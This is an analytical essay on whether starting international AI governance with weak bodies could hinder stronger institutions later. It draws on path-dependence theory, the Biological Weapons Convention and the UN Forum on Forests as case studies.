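# Could Weak First Institutions Block Stronger International AI Governance?

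## Starting with a weak body: the proposal and the objection

International AI governance is the collection of agreements, standards and organisations through which states try to manage artificial intelligence together. Countries and companies have adopted hundreds of guides, frameworks and principles, but Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, still describes the international response as fragmented and "overwhelmingly non-binding". Many people who work on the subject think advanced AI will need rules that bind states and inspectors who can check whether states follow them. Few governments are ready to accept either, so a common proposal is to start with a weaker institution, such as a forum, a scientific panel or a network of testing bodies, and strengthen it as knowledge and trust grow. The objection is that starting this way could itself make stronger governance harder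 to achieve.

### What an international institution consists of

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a review of proposals for new AI bodies, applies the term "institution" to formal organisations with a founding document, such as the World Health Organization, to the small secretariats that look after a single treaty, and to informal clubs of states such as the G7.

Five features determine what such a body can do: its members, mandate, decision rule, secretariat and powers. The members are usually states. The mandate is the formal statement of what the body may and may not do. The decision rule sets how members reach a result, for instance by majority or by consensus, which lets any member block a decision by objecting. The secretariat is the permanent staff who do the work between meetings. The body's powers may be limited to publishing a report or may extend to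 entering a member's facilities.

A body's formal structure doesn't show how much power it has. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) scored fifteen AI bodies and instruments from 0 to 5 by how many of five features each had: a published charter, permanent staff, its own funding, voting rules and a clear list of members. The Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly rich countries that promotes responsible AI but cannot require anything of anyone, scored four. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which is a binding treaty, got the same score.

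Here, a weak institution is an international body or agreement that cannot bind, inspect or penalise its members, though it may share information, convene meetings or make recommendations. A strong institution has binding rules and some power to verify or enforce them. Many arrangements fall in between, such as a treaty with binding duties but no inspectors.

The Internet Governance Forum, which the UN Secretary-General set up in 2006, is near the weak end. Its *Overview of IGF* gives its mandate as discussing public policy on the internet and helping other organisations talk to one another. It can make recommendations where appropriate but has no oversight role, according to a background paper from the forum. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is near the strong end. States that sign safeguards agreements with the agency must account to it for their nuclear material and admit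 its inspectors, and it can report a breach to the UN Security Council.

Weak institutions mostly produce soft law, meaning non-binding written commitments between states, such as declarations, principles and codes. Soft law can still change behaviour, as Maas and Villalobos point out, but it is vaguer and harder to enforce than a treaty.

AI already has many such bodies. *The AI governance regime complex* (Geith, 2026) describes them as new and partly overlapping, and an earlier inventory by Geith and colleagues counted more than a hundred. A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions that deal with one subject without a clear order of authority among them. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the idea in a 2004 study of plant genetic resources. In a regime complex, nobody is responsible for deciding when a weak body should give way to a stronger one, and a state that dislikes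 one forum can use another instead.

### A staged proposal

One argument for starting with a weak body is that governments won't yet accept a strong one. Chesterman writes that when the UN discussed AI at its Summit of the Future in 2024, there was neither the appetite nor the money for an ambitious new structure. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that some researchers think new treaties and institutions are infeasible for now, and expect declarations and non-binding agreements to lead to stronger ones.

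Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, has worked out one such path in detail. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024, made public in July 2025) describes four institutions for frontier AI, meaning the largest general-purpose models. One of them is an International AI Agency modeled on the IAEA. It would write safety standards, check that states and companies follow them, and spread access to the technology. Belfield's path to it has five phases. The right-hand column below adds what governments and companies would have to do in each phase.

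| Phase | What happens | What others must concede |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, evaluate the newest generation for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological or cyber attacks | Access to models for testing |
| 2 | The institutes share data, staff and test methods through an international network | Some confidential information |
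| 3 | Governments use the regular AI summits to agree on risk thresholds and common safeguards | A public commitment |
| 4 | Monitors compare companies' published policies with the rules and with independent findings, then try out remote monitoring of chips | Evidence of how they use computing power |
| 5 | Auditors visit the largest data centres to check that nobody has tampered with the monitoring features | Physical access |

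Belfield expects each phase to create demand for the next. Tests produce evidence about how serious the risks are, which helps states that disagree about them. Companies do not want to hand over the same information in a dozen formats, so they press the institutes to align their methods. Once the institutes agree on the best way to run a test and governments write it into domestic rules, that method becomes a standard. Governments that enforce a standard at home then want to know that others are not undercutting them, which creates demand for monitoring.

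A second and much harder source of pressure is what Belfield calls a Secure Chips Agreement, under which the few countries that make the most advanced AI chips would withhold them from states that did not meet the agency's standards. The plan therefore does not depend on goodwill alone. Its drawback is narrower membership, since Belfield thinks an agency made up of US allies, without China, is the likelier outcome.

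By the definitions above, the institution is weak through the first three phases. It stops being weak during phase four, when it begins monitoring companies' hardware. That monitoring requires permission or legal force, whereas anyone can compare what a company has published with what it promised.

Belfield's precedent for crossing that line is the IAEA, whose first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Its model agreement on inspections came in the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding. The precedent is weaker than it looks because the IAEA's founding statute already gave it the task of ensuring, as far as it could, that its assistance served no military purpose. AI safety institutes began with a narrower task, which is to measure and advise. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), eleven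 of the twenty jurisdictions have such an institute or an equivalent, and none gives its institute the duty of monitoring for breaches of AI prohibitions. Governments would have to change the institutes' mandates to attach consequences to their findings.

Other staged plans begin with different steps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes one that begins with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese heads of state and some transparency measures, and later expands to other countries. It presents this sequence as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

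### The objection

In 2018 Canada and France proposed an International Panel on AI. The United States vetoed it at the G7 the following year, and talks moved to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. During those talks, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, asked whether governing AI required one central organisation or could be done by many. They drew on the history of trade, environmental and security agreements. Several of the dangers they found in centralisation have since become the standard worries about starting with a poor institution.

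An institution that survives but remains ineffective, they wrote, may become "a blockade against better efforts". A flagship institution that fails in public could also hurt unrelated proposals, because governments may lose confidence in AI governance or in international governance as a whole. Creating a central body may also divide scarce political attention, cost a great deal to negotiate, and draw discussion away from organisations that already have experience.

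The evidence for these warnings is thin. Cihon and colleagues give no historical example of the blockade or of the damage from public failure. Their example of difficult reform is the International Labour Organization, which struggled in the 1990s to change how it made rules and who took part. They base their point about attention on a commentary from 2000 about environmental governance.

More importantly, they were warning about a badly designed central body, not about weak institutions. A central body is a single institution that coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues. The journal version, *Fragmentation and the Future*, keeps the conclusion that locking in an inadequate structure may be worse than leaving governance fragmented. That conclusion doesn't necessarily apply to weak institutions, because a powerful central body can also be badly designed, and a weak institution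 can be one of many and well suited to a small job.

Applying the argument to weak first institutions therefore extends it, and some parts apply better than others. A weak body could plausibly block a stronger one if it claims the whole subject, because any rival would then look like duplication. A network that only tests models leaves more room for other bodies. Public failure is less of a danger for a body that promised little and that few people watch. Founding a forum takes less attention and effort than founding a treaty organisation, although a long series of forums could take as much. Cihon and colleagues address weakness directly in one passage, on how states choose between venues, where they note that a government can placate critics at home by moving an issue to a "toothless forum".

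The same paper contains some support for the opposite view, that modest arrangements make it easier to establish stronger ones later. The World Trade Organization, one of its examples of a powerful central body, developed from earlier trade agreements over decades.

In *Foundations for the Future* (2021), Charlotte Stix, then a doctoral researcher in Eindhoven, argued that early choices matter so much because new institutions are hard to change once they exist. Stix also argued that governments facing a sudden shock tend to use the institutions and legal texts they already have, because that is quicker than creating new ones. Stix adds that the founding members of a coordinating body will probably set its focus, which may give them a lasting advantage, and that the initial set-up may largely determine how quickly the body can react later.

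This only partly supports the critics. Stix's worked example is a possible European AI agency, whose member states already share a legislature and a court, and a global body would have neither. Stix also says early institutions may "constrain or catalyse" later governance, and thinks a decision to found nothing can have lasting effects too.

### Four different claims

The objection, usually raised as a single worry, is better treated as four claims, because each depends on different facts and could be true even if the others are false.

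Lock-in means that a weak body stays weak although most of those concerned would now choose something else. It is the extreme result of path dependence, a process in which early choices make later alternatives harder or less likely, even when those alternatives would be better. A weak body is locked in only if those concerned really want change and something about the existing arrangement, such as its decision rule or the investments people have made around it, prevents that change. A body's long survival proves neither condition. The UN General Assembly renewed the Internet Governance Forum in 2010 for five more years on its original mandate, according to the forum, and CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* reports that it made the forum permanent in December 2025. States took the 2025 decision by consensus, according to the ITU's *WSIS+20 Review*. Governments may have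 exactly the forum they want, or renewal may have been the only option that nobody would block, and the vote alone doesn't show which.

Crowding out happens when a weak measure reduces the attention, money or support available for a stronger one, which it can do even if it lasts only a year. This requires that resources such as ministers' time, negotiators, research budgets and public patience are limited, and that some of what the weak measure uses would otherwise have gone to the stronger one. If the diplomats who staff an AI forum would otherwise have spent the year on fisheries, the forum hasn't taken their time away from an AI treaty.

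In pre-emption, a government or company that wants to avoid stronger rules uses the existing body as a reason not to create or empower another. This works only if an audience accepts the excuse and the opponent would have given way without it. The last condition is the hardest to establish. If a powerful state would have refused anyway, the excuse did not change the outcome.

A weak body could discredit international AI governance by failing, but only if it fails publicly and people conclude that such governance does not work, rather than that this body had no powers. The League of Nations does not fit this claim well. It failed very publicly, and governments responded by founding the United Nations, though it took a world war to get them to do so.

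Pre-emption and discredit also depend on opposite beliefs about the weak body. It works as an excuse for not building a stronger one only while people think it is doing something useful, and it discredits later proposals only once they no longer think so. A critic who predicts both needs to explain which audience will believe what, and when.

### Compared with what?

Each of the four claims compares starting with a weak body to either having none for now or waiting for a strong one.

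A weak body does some good while it exists, and it may also change the chance of getting a strong one. It is better than nothing if it raises that chance at all, or if the good it does outweighs the harm of lowering it. If the strong institution would be worth twenty times what the weak one delivers, starting with the weak one does net harm when it lowers the chance of the strong one by more than five percentage points. There have been too few comparable treaties to detect a shift of that size, so much of the argument has to rest on mechanisms and close study of single cases.

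Few dispute that a strong institution would do more than a weak one. To justify holding out, the critic has to show that refusing the weak one makes the strong one more likely or brings it sooner. Chesterman's view that major change in global institutions requires a crisis gives some support to waiting, since a crisis might produce a strong agreement whether or not a forum already exists. Stix's point about shocks favors starting with the weak body, because governments in a hurry use what they have. Even when waiting succeeds, it takes time. Cihon and colleagues note that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force.

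## Why an international body's first mandate is hard to change

Lock-in requires something to keep a weak mandate in place after most members have come to want a stronger one. The best-developed theory of what could do this comes from political science. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) took an idea that economists had used to explain why some technologies beat others and applied it to institutions.

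### Increasing returns

Pierson uses "path dependence" for processes in which each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely, because the benefits of staying grow compared with those of switching. Economists call this increasing returns. People often use "path dependence" more loosely, to mean only that history matters.

Pierson illustrates path dependence with an urn that holds one black ball and one red one. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The share of red balls eventually settles, but it can settle almost anywhere between none and all, and the process would not favour red even if red were the better colour. The earliest draws have the most influence on the final share. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from one half to two thirds, whereas the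 hundredth draw changes the chance by less than a percentage point.

The economist Brian Arthur identified four features that produce this pattern in technology: set-up costs, learning, coordination and adaptive expectations. Pierson, following the economic historian Douglass North, argues that institutions have them too, and each can be found in an international body.

Setting up an international body takes so much time and effort that members prefer to keep what they already have. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on a 26 percent cut in tariffs. The trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38 percent cut, according to figures that Cihon and colleagues cite. A government that dislikes part of the result has to decide whether changing it is worth another seven years of talks.

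An existing body has an advantage over any new one because it has learned how to do its work. The commissions that kept the Rhine and the Danube open to shipping ran their own vessels and wrote detailed rules for navigation. Both survived the First World War, which ended most of Europe's other regional organisations. The victors changed the commissions' membership but kept the commissions, probably in part because nobody else knew how to do the work.

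Coordination makes a body more useful to each member as others join it or adapt to it. Every country that joined the Universal Postal Union after 1874 made membership more valuable for the rest. Outsiders also adapt. Cihon and colleagues describe environmental negotiators who kept trade measures out of their treaties for fear of conflicting with World Trade Organization rules.

Adaptive expectations, the tendency to back whatever one expects others to back, can also keep a weak body weak. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, describes how Algeria tried to revive the Arab Maghreb Union, a North African economic organisation, with a summit in 2001. The Moroccan foreign minister stayed away and the meeting collapsed.

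Increasing returns should tie members more tightly to a strong institution than to a weak one. A forum with a handful of staff costs little to set up, and nobody rebuilds a laboratory or a customs post around its recommendations. If increasing returns were the only thing keeping institutions in place, weak bodies would be the easiest to abandon.

Weak first institutions may be hard to upgrade. North observed that if a society's institutions reward piracy, people will invest in becoming good pirates. A body that only holds discussions rewards diplomats for drafting statements that everyone can sign, and it hires people who are good at running conferences. After ten years it is better at both but no closer to having inspectors. It is therefore a less promising base for an inspectorate than its age and budget might suggest, though not obviously worse than having no body at all.

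### From national politics to international bodies

Pierson thinks increasing returns are stronger in politics than in markets. A badly run firm loses customers to its competitors, but few political institutions face a rival that can put them out of business. Political results are hard to measure, so mistakes go uncorrected. Politicians also have short time horizons, and changing course usually hurts whoever is in office now and benefits a successor. In 1981 David Stockman, the American budget director, declined to spend political capital on a pension shortfall due in 2010, which he called "some other guy's problem". Founders also often make institutions hard to change on purpose, to protect them from later opponents or to make their own promises believable.

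Most of Pierson's examples come from national politics, and international bodies differ in two relevant ways. A state can leave an organisation or found a rival, which a citizen who dislikes a law cannot do. Pierson mentions international relations as one area of politics where institutions may really compete. On the other hand, a national government can sometimes order everyone to switch at once, as Britain did with metric units, but no authority can do that to states. It isn't clear which difference matters more. If two or three countries dominate a technology, the freedom to found a rival body may matter little unless those countries join it.

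Pierson also warns against assuming that an institution exists because it is useful, since it may have started by accident or outlived its purpose. It is just as unsafe to assume that a limited body must be locked in. The Universal Postal Union has lasted 150 years without lock-in because its members still want to send one another mail. Better evidence of lock-in would be a change that most members have endorsed but the rules have held up. The International Atomic Energy Agency comes close to providing such a case. In 1999 its General Conference approved an amendment to enlarge the agency's governing board. Two thirds of the members had to ratify it, and a quarter of a century later too few had done so. Most of those that had not ratified it had no strong objection and never got round to it.

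The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis raised a more basic objection, that path dependence matters only if a better option was available at the time. If none was, the first choice may be regrettable in hindsight, but it was not a mistake. Pierson replies that scholars still need to explain how the outcome came about, but he accepts that availability is probably the right test for policy. Critics of weak AI bodies may find this test hard to meet. If governments would not have accepted anything stronger when a forum was founded, the forum displaced nothing, and it can do harm only later, if something stronger becomes possible and the forum hinders it.

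### How decision rules add to the problem

Decision rules can keep a mandate from changing even if nobody has invested anything in it. Suppose every member must accept before an organisation can add inspections to its mandate. If each of *n* members accepts independently with probability *p*, the chance that all of them accept is *pⁿ*.

| Members | Chance that all accept if each is 95% likely to | Chance that all accept if each is 99% likely to |
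|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| 190 | 0.00006 | 0.15 |

If a body with 190 members, roughly the size of the United Nations, requires unanimity, a proposal that each government is independently 95 percent likely to accept would pass about once in 17,000 attempts. For an even chance of passing, each government would have to be 99.6 percent likely to accept. Under a two-thirds rule, a proposal with 95 percent likely acceptance from each government would pass almost every time, because on average nine or ten would refuse and blocking it would take 64.

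The figure of 0.00006 is much too low as a forecast. Governments follow allies, vote in blocs and react to the same disasters, which makes unanimity more likely than a formula for independent decisions implies. If the 190 states acted as ten blocs, each 95 percent likely to accept, the chance of unanimity would be back at 0.60. Negotiators also rewrite a text until the last objector can accept it, and a small state that dislikes the result will often stay silent rather than object alone.

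Some behaviour, however, makes a mandate harder to change. A member that knows its objection can block a proposal can hold out for a concession, and rivals may oppose a proposal because the other side wants it. Both could matter a great deal for weapons or frontier AI, though probably not much for postal rates.

When a body decides by consensus, its most reluctant member is a better guide to whether its mandate will change than the number of members. The chance that all members agree cannot be higher than the chance that the least willing one does, however closely governments follow one another. If one state is only 10 percent likely to accept inspections, a proposal for inspections has at most a 10 percent chance of passing, whether the body has ten members or 190. The usual way to raise that limit is to weaken the proposal, so when a consensus body does change its mandate, it tends to change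 it less than most members wanted.

Consensus rules protect a strong first mandate as much as a weak one. Once a treaty provides for inspectors, a single objector can't remove them. The first mandate therefore matters, but this is a reason to hold out for a strong one only if a strong one is available.

### How long international bodies last

More international organisations disappear than one would expect if first mandates were as hard to change as the theory suggests. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra et al., 2023) cites a widely used dataset in which 200 of the 534 organisations created since 1815 no longer exist. On a slightly longer list of 561 organisations that states founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 (39 percent) had gone by 2015. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average, and about half were gone within two decades.

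Many of the 218 defunct organisations continued in another form. Successors replaced 61, and another 40 merged with or were absorbed by other organisations. Members formally dissolved 58 and let 48 fall into disuse. Few founders set an end date, so only four organisations ended because their founding treaty expired.

Global organisations were less likely to disappear than regional ones (28 percent against 41 percent). The risk was highest in an organisation's first three decades, and those that reached fifty years were fairly safe. This age pattern fits Pierson's theory, because an older body has had longer to build up experience and commitments. It would also appear if useless bodies disappeared early and most of those left were useful.

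The longer list includes only organisations that states founded directly and gave a permanent secretariat. It leaves out bodies that other organisations created, such as the UN's Internet Governance Forum, and would exclude many of the AI bodies created so far. It also doesn't separate weak mandates from strong ones, so nobody can use it to tell whether weak bodies are especially likely to last.

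An organisation can also exist without doing much. Gray looked for such cases among 70 international economic organisations between 1948 and 2013. All of them aimed at free trade among their members, so Gray could compare them by how much their members traded. For each year, a standard economic model predicted that amount from the size of the members' economies, the distance between them and similar factors. Gray counted an organisation as alive if it met at least once that year and its members traded at least as much as predicted. If it kept operating but its members traded less than predicted, Gray called it a zombie. Gray counted it as dead if the main yearbook of international organisations left it out or listed it as inactive.

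Counting each organisation once per year, about 52 percent were alive, 38 percent were zombies and 10 percent were dead. The line between alive and zombie is rough. Members may trade less than predicted because of a war or a bad port, and an organisation that does little for trade may be useful in other ways. The 38 percent is best read as an estimate of how often these organisations kept meeting while falling short of their main purpose.

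Gray explains zombie organisations more by their staff than by their voting rules. Organisations were more likely to be alive if their secretariats had real authority to act, or if they were based in cities where capable people wanted to live. Gray measured a city's appeal by the extra pay the US State Department gives its employees for working there, which was nothing for Brussels and 50 percent for Freetown in Sierra Leone. These are correlations, and governments that don't want an organisation to work may also deny its staff authority. Gray tried to account for this by controlling for how similarly the members voted at the UN.

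One of the cases looks much like Pierson's urn. Caribbean governments put the secretariat of CARICOM, their trade organisation, in Georgetown to acknowledge the role of Guyana's prime minister in founding the organisation. Guyana was doing reasonably well by regional standards then, but it later became one of the poorest countries in the hemisphere, and Georgetown became dangerous. Decades after the founding, the secretariat's location was still making it hard to fill senior posts.

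Zombie organizations can recover. The Arab Maghreb Union, for example, met in full in 2012 for the first time in eighteen years. In a later policy brief, *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, Gray (2026) argues that stagnation need not mean failure, because a body that keeps meeting keeps its legal authority and institutional memory, and can use both when politics changes. An idle body can still be used to pre-empt a stronger one, but Gray's figures don't measure how often that happens.

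### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, agreed in 1972 and in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The ban is legally binding, so the convention only partly fits the sense of "weak institution" used here, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

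The negotiators knew about the gap. A British draft of 1969 would have let the UN investigate alleged attacks, but the final text left this out. The Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory. The United States had just given up its own biological weapons, which it thought had little military value, and did not insist on inspections. The Soviet Union then ran a very large secret biological weapons programme for most of the convention's first two decades, as Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

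In 1994 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a group to negotiate a verification protocol. By 2001 it had a draft under which states would declare their relevant facilities, receive visits and accept investigations run by a new organisation. That July the United States rejected the draft and said that further changes would not make it acceptable. It argued that the protocol would fail to catch violators while exposing biodefence work and commercial secrets. The group worked by consensus, so the negotiations ended. The members went back to holding meetings, and in 2006 they gave the convention a three-person support unit.

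In 2022, members of the Biological Weapons Convention created a working group to look at ways of strengthening it, including verification and legally binding measures. The group was still meeting in December 2026, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged it to step up controls because AI could greatly increase the threat of biological weapons (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI boosting biological weapons threat*). Prior (2026) points out in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* that the convention has 189 members and still no independent inspection body.

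The formal rules of the Biological Weapons Convention were not the main reason it has gone more than fifty years without a verification system, even though that history resembles lock-in by a weak first version. A majority of members can adopt an amendment, which then binds only the states that accept it, and a protocol would also have bound only those that joined. The states that wanted verification could therefore have gone ahead in 2001 without the United States. They didn't, mainly because a system that left out the world's largest biotechnology industry would have been worth much less to them.

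The American objections support the same conclusion. They concerned what the draft would do, and would have applied equally without an earlier treaty. The United States did propose national laws and codes of conduct under the existing convention instead, which looks something like pre-emption, but it did so later that year, after it had already rejected the protocol.

A better argument for blaming the weak start is that negotiators separated biological from chemical weapons before 1972. Britain had proposed this so that biological weapons, the easier subject, could be dealt with first, but until 1971 the Soviet Union and many other states wanted a single treaty on both. The Chemical Weapons Convention took until 1993, and it included declarations, inspectors and an organisation to run them. The United States joined it, so the country was not against inspections in general. If negotiators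 had kept the two subjects together, biological weapons might have got inspectors as well, though only after another two decades without a ban.

Demanding inspections in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention might have prevented any treaty. Biological weapons are much harder to inspect for than chemical weapons, because a laboratory can grow what it needs from a tiny sample, there may be no stockpile to find, and the same equipment makes vaccines. Banning biological weapons early and separately may have done some harm, but state opposition mostly explains why they lack the inspections that chemical weapons have. Inspections were not an available option in 1972, so the choice made then was not clearly a mistake by Liebowitz and Margolis's test.

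### Changing a body without amending its mandate

Institutions can change without formal amendment. *Life, Death, Inertia, Change* (2020) criticises accounts of international organisations that consider only whether a body exists, has gained members or has revised its charter, because they miss much of what happens inside it. The political scientists James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen name several kinds of gradual change, of which layering, conversion and drift matter most here.

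Layering means adding new rules beside the old ones. For example, after its inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, the International Atomic Energy Agency drew up an Additional Protocol in 1997 that gives inspectors wider access in any state that accepts it. This did not require amending the agency's statute. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention likewise began exchanging yearly declarations in 1987 about their laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, though many send none. The weakness of layering is that voluntary additions are the easiest to agree on, but the states that others most want to inspect are the least likely to volunteer.

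In conversion, members put an existing body to a new use. West African governments founded ECOWAS in 1975 to integrate their economies, but it achieved little in trade. In 1990 it sent troops into Liberia's civil war, and it later built a peacekeeping system that, according to Gray, is widely regarded as the most effective in Africa. A disappointing first mandate therefore does not always settle a body's future. However, ECOWAS had advantages that an AI forum might lack, including a nearby war and a regional power, Nigeria, that was willing to supply most of the soldiers.

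Drift happens when the rules stay the same while the world changes, and it usually makes a weak body weaker. The scope of the 1972 biological weapons ban has held up fairly well, because it covers agents of any origin, including organisms that nobody could have made at the time. The means of checking compliance have not kept up. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that new measures must now cover risks from AI as well as threats to agriculture and materiel. An AI body with a fixed mandate would probably drift faster. If its founders told it to test chatbots, the serious risks could come from something else within a few years.

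States can also abandon a body and start again, as they did when they replaced the International Refugee Organization with the UN High Commissioner for Refugees in the early 1950s. Starting again gets around the consensus rule because the founders of a new organisation choose its members and voting rules, and a state that would have blocked reform of the old one cannot stop them. How often this works depends on the subject. Technical organisations that end tend to merge or pass their work to a successor, while security organisations more often dissolve or fade away with nothing to replace them. AI governance has elements of both, and the parts that would need inspectors are closest to security.

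In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Anton Leicht gives a different reason to doubt that a first mandate will hold. Leicht argues that governments disagree widely about AI's importance, and that each will change its mind, perhaps several times, faster than diplomats can negotiate. Whenever leaders "wake up" to AI, they will reopen bargains that officials struck when the subject seemed minor.

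Leicht's main example is the European Union's AI Act, which began as technical legislation on what most politicians considered a side issue. When AI became prominent, ministers and heads of government took over from their advisers, who had treated the law as consumer regulation, and began to judge it as economic policy with some security implications. They had little reason to respect compromises that others had reached with different priorities. Negotiators revised the law's structure, and it almost failed. Leicht concludes that lasting agreements are more likely after a shock, and that researchers should have narrow proposals ready for one.

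If Leicht is right, critics of weak first institutions worry too much, because an old forum won't stop leaders who really want a strong agreement. But a strong early agreement would then be no safer than a weak one, which weakens the case for holding out for one. The AI Act example also doesn't quite fit an established international body, because the Act was still a draft when leaders reopened it. Once states have founded a body, its decision rule applies, and leaders who want to change its mandate have to persuade the other states or go elsewhere.

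More attention from leaders does not necessarily produce stronger rules. In the autumn of 2001, a few months after the United States rejected the biological weapons protocol, someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. Biological weapons became a top priority in Washington, but that December the American delegation tried to end the mandate of the group negotiating the protocol.

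## Institutions that governments create to avoid stronger rules

Radoslav Dimitrov, a political scientist at Western University in Canada, argues that some governments want an institution's mandate to be weak. He uses the term "empty institution" for a body whose mandate deliberately excludes making or carrying out policy. A weak mandate can also last unintentionally, because the rules make it hard to change or nobody tries to change it.

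An institution is empty only if its founders deliberately designed it to achieve little. Many other bodies achieve little because they run short of money or their members quarrel. Later writers have sometimes dropped this condition. The Cairo Review (2023), for example, applied the term to the whole series of UN climate conferences because they have failed to prevent dangerous warming. But those conferences also produced the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emission limits for rich countries, so it is very unlikely that their founders meant them to produce nothing.

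### Why not create nothing?

Dimitrov asks why states that don't want rules create powerless bodies, when refusing the rules would be cheaper than founding an organisation and sending delegates to it every year.

In *Hostage to Norms*, Dimitrov (2005) argued that governments feel obliged to keep cooperating on the environment even after talks fail. This norm stops them from walking away, so they look for a way to stay without agreeing to anything. Dimitrov's other, more cynical explanation is that some institutions are "decoys", which governments set up to pre-empt real rules.

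Dimitrov developed the decoy idea in a 2019 article, *Empty Institutions in Global Environmental Politics*. He found that an empty institution hides failed negotiations, because the public sees a new organisation or accord instead of a collapsed conference. It also neutralises pressure for real policy, because governments can point campaigners to what already exists. In an interview for The Ecopolitics Podcast's *Multilateral Agreements and Institutions in Global Ecopolitics* (2021), he described the governments' excuse as "We don't need anything else". He added that if talks ended with no agreement at all, campaigners would know it and keep pushing.

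If the norm explains the new body, we would expect every government to go along with it, including those that wanted a treaty, and nobody needs to have planned it. If the body is a decoy, we would expect the opponents of strong rules to be the ones who propose it and later defend it.

Much of Dimitrov's evidence comes from talks he attended. He has taken part in various UN environmental negotiations since 1999, according to The Ecopolitics Podcast. Few scholars get such access, since most observers cannot enter the rooms where delegates bargain. He also had a formal role in the European Union's climate delegation from 2009, so he saw some of the talks from the side that wanted stronger treaties. A more serious limit is that he picked his cases as examples of emptiness: the UN Forum on Forests, the UN Commission on Sustainable Development and the Copenhagen Accord on climate change. They can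 show how governments make an empty institution, but not what share of weak institutions are empty.

### How talks on a forest treaty produced a forum

In 1990 the G7 called for a global treaty on forests. Developing countries led by Malaysia and India resisted, and at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992 governments adopted a non-binding statement of principles instead. From 1995 to 2000 they continued talks in two temporary UN bodies, the Intergovernmental Panel on Forests followed by the Intergovernmental Forum on Forests. The United States, which had favoured a treaty in 1990, came to oppose one, while Malaysia moved from opposing a treaty towards supporting one.

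According to the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth (2000), by early 2000 Canada, the European Union and Russia wanted a binding treaty, while the United States, Switzerland, New Zealand and India did not. Dimitrov describes the United States and Brazil as the core of the opposition, supported by most developing countries.

With time running out, the United States proposed a permanent UN forum for non-binding discussions. Dimitrov, who was in the room, recalls that the United States made the proposal during an impressive speech about the value of forests, and that everyone else opposed it at first. Canada refused to accept a forum until there was progress towards a treaty.

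The two sides reached a compromise on the last night of talks in New York. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Fourth Session of the Intergovernmental Forum on Forests* (2000), part of a daily reporting service on environmental negotiations, shows them still deadlocked over a few words at two in the morning. Canada wanted the text to mention developing a legal framework, and the G77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, objected to the word "develop". A handful of delegations met privately and, before six o'clock, agreed on a sentence that both sides could accept. Under it, governments would discuss within five years whether to recommend "the parameters of a mandate for developing" such a framework. This kept the word Canada wanted but required several stages of deliberation before governments could start developing a framework.

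The American proposal fits Dimitrov's decoy explanation, but the deal also needed Canada, which accepted the Forum for a different reason. Canada was the treaty's leading champion and thought it had secured a first step. Its delegate said he was proud of achieving what his country had wanted for so long. People who favour a staged approach to AI governance might well see a similar deal as a first step too.

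### The mandate and what became of it

The UN's Economic and Social Council founded the Forum on 18 October 2000, without a vote. According to Dimitrov, countries went through its founding documents word by word to make sure it could not make forest policy, carry it out, or fund the forest policies of others.

The founding resolution is less blunt than that. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization reproduced most of the text (FAO 2001), which lists tasks for the Forum that include policy development, coordination, mobilising money and monitoring progress through governments' reports. But the Forum cannot adopt binding rules, has no large fund of its own, and has no inspectors to check what governments report, so it is plainly a weak institution. Whether it is also an empty one depends on why it lacks these powers, and the main evidence for that is Dimitrov's own observation of the drafting.

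The Forum's later work supports his view on carrying out and funding policy more than his view on formulating it. Members have agreed on global forest goals and a voluntary instrument, which are a soft form of policy. A financing network under the Forum has supported 39 countries since 2015, but the Forum is not an implementing agency, so it cannot draw on the large environmental funds that pay for forest projects.

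Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 11–15 May 2026* (2026) describes the Forum as being in poor condition when it met that month. Voluntary contributions had fallen by 53 percent in 2025, and UN-wide cuts had reduced its regular budget by 15 percent, although members had given its secretariat extra tasks in 2024. Only 48 governments, less than a quarter of the membership, had submitted national reports. China had offered in 2013 to host and pay for a branch of the financing network, but six rounds of negotiation had not produced an agreement. One participant thought donors stayed away partly because the Forum was "a talk shop". The world's forest area had shrunk by 40 million hectares over ten years.

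The United States, once a top donor, appeared only once that week, to dissociate itself from the election of an Iranian vice-chair. This fits poorly with the decoy explanation, since a government that relied on the Forum to avoid stronger rules would presumably help keep it running. But the United States may no longer need the Forum for that purpose. Delegates from likely donor countries said privately that forests were a low priority, so there may be little pressure left for stronger rules.

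### Did the Forum prevent a treaty?

Governments failed to agree on a forest treaty in 1992, 1997 and 2000, all before the Forum existed, so the Forum cannot have been the original obstacle. It could still have made a later treaty less likely. The best test of this came in 2005, when the five-year clause fell due.

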